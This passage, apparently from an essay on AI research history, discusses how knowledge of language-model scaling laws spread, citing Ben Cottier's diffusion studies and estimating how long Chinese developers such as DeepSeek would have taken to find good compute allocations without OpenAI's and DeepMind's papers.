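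At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described the OpenAI group as "among the first to recognize" the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020, so others may have been close behind. In an online debate with Gwern in August 2020, one participant argued that companies would keep enlarging their models because larger models worked better, whether or not they believed in any grand hypothesis. On this view, OpenAI was at most a few years ahead. Gwern replied that a few years could decide who got there first, and that companies had ignored such obvious opportunities before.

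The most systematic study of how this knowledge spread is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which examined nine models similar to GPT-3 and concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities and the release of open-source tools had sped up their development. In a companion piece, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) names access to compute as the main obstacle, and knowing how to allocate compute is of little use to a developer without enough chips.

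Cottier also estimated that publishing all of GPT-3's training settings would save a team that copied the model about 8 per cent of the compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 per cent. For EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that based its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's settings, the saving was perhaps two weeks. Access to GPT-3's training code would have saved the group about two months. These are informed guesses from case studies, and they concern settings and code rather than scaling laws. By comparison, the right division of compute would have saved about 40 per cent of GPT-3's compute, around five times as much as the settings.

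No one has published an estimate of how much longer Chinese developers would have taken without the two papers, but some dates give a rough idea. The leading Western laboratories took 26 months to correct OpenAI's division of compute between model size and training data, even though they could read its paper. DeepSeek published its own measurement 22 months after DeepMind's, although Liang had founded the company only in 2023. If OpenAI and DeepMind had not published, a Chinese team with a large cluster and a commercial reason to economize could plausibly have found a good division in 2024 or 2025, roughly two to four years after DeepMind actually published one. Chinese developers would have learned from GPT-3 long before then that larger models were worth building.
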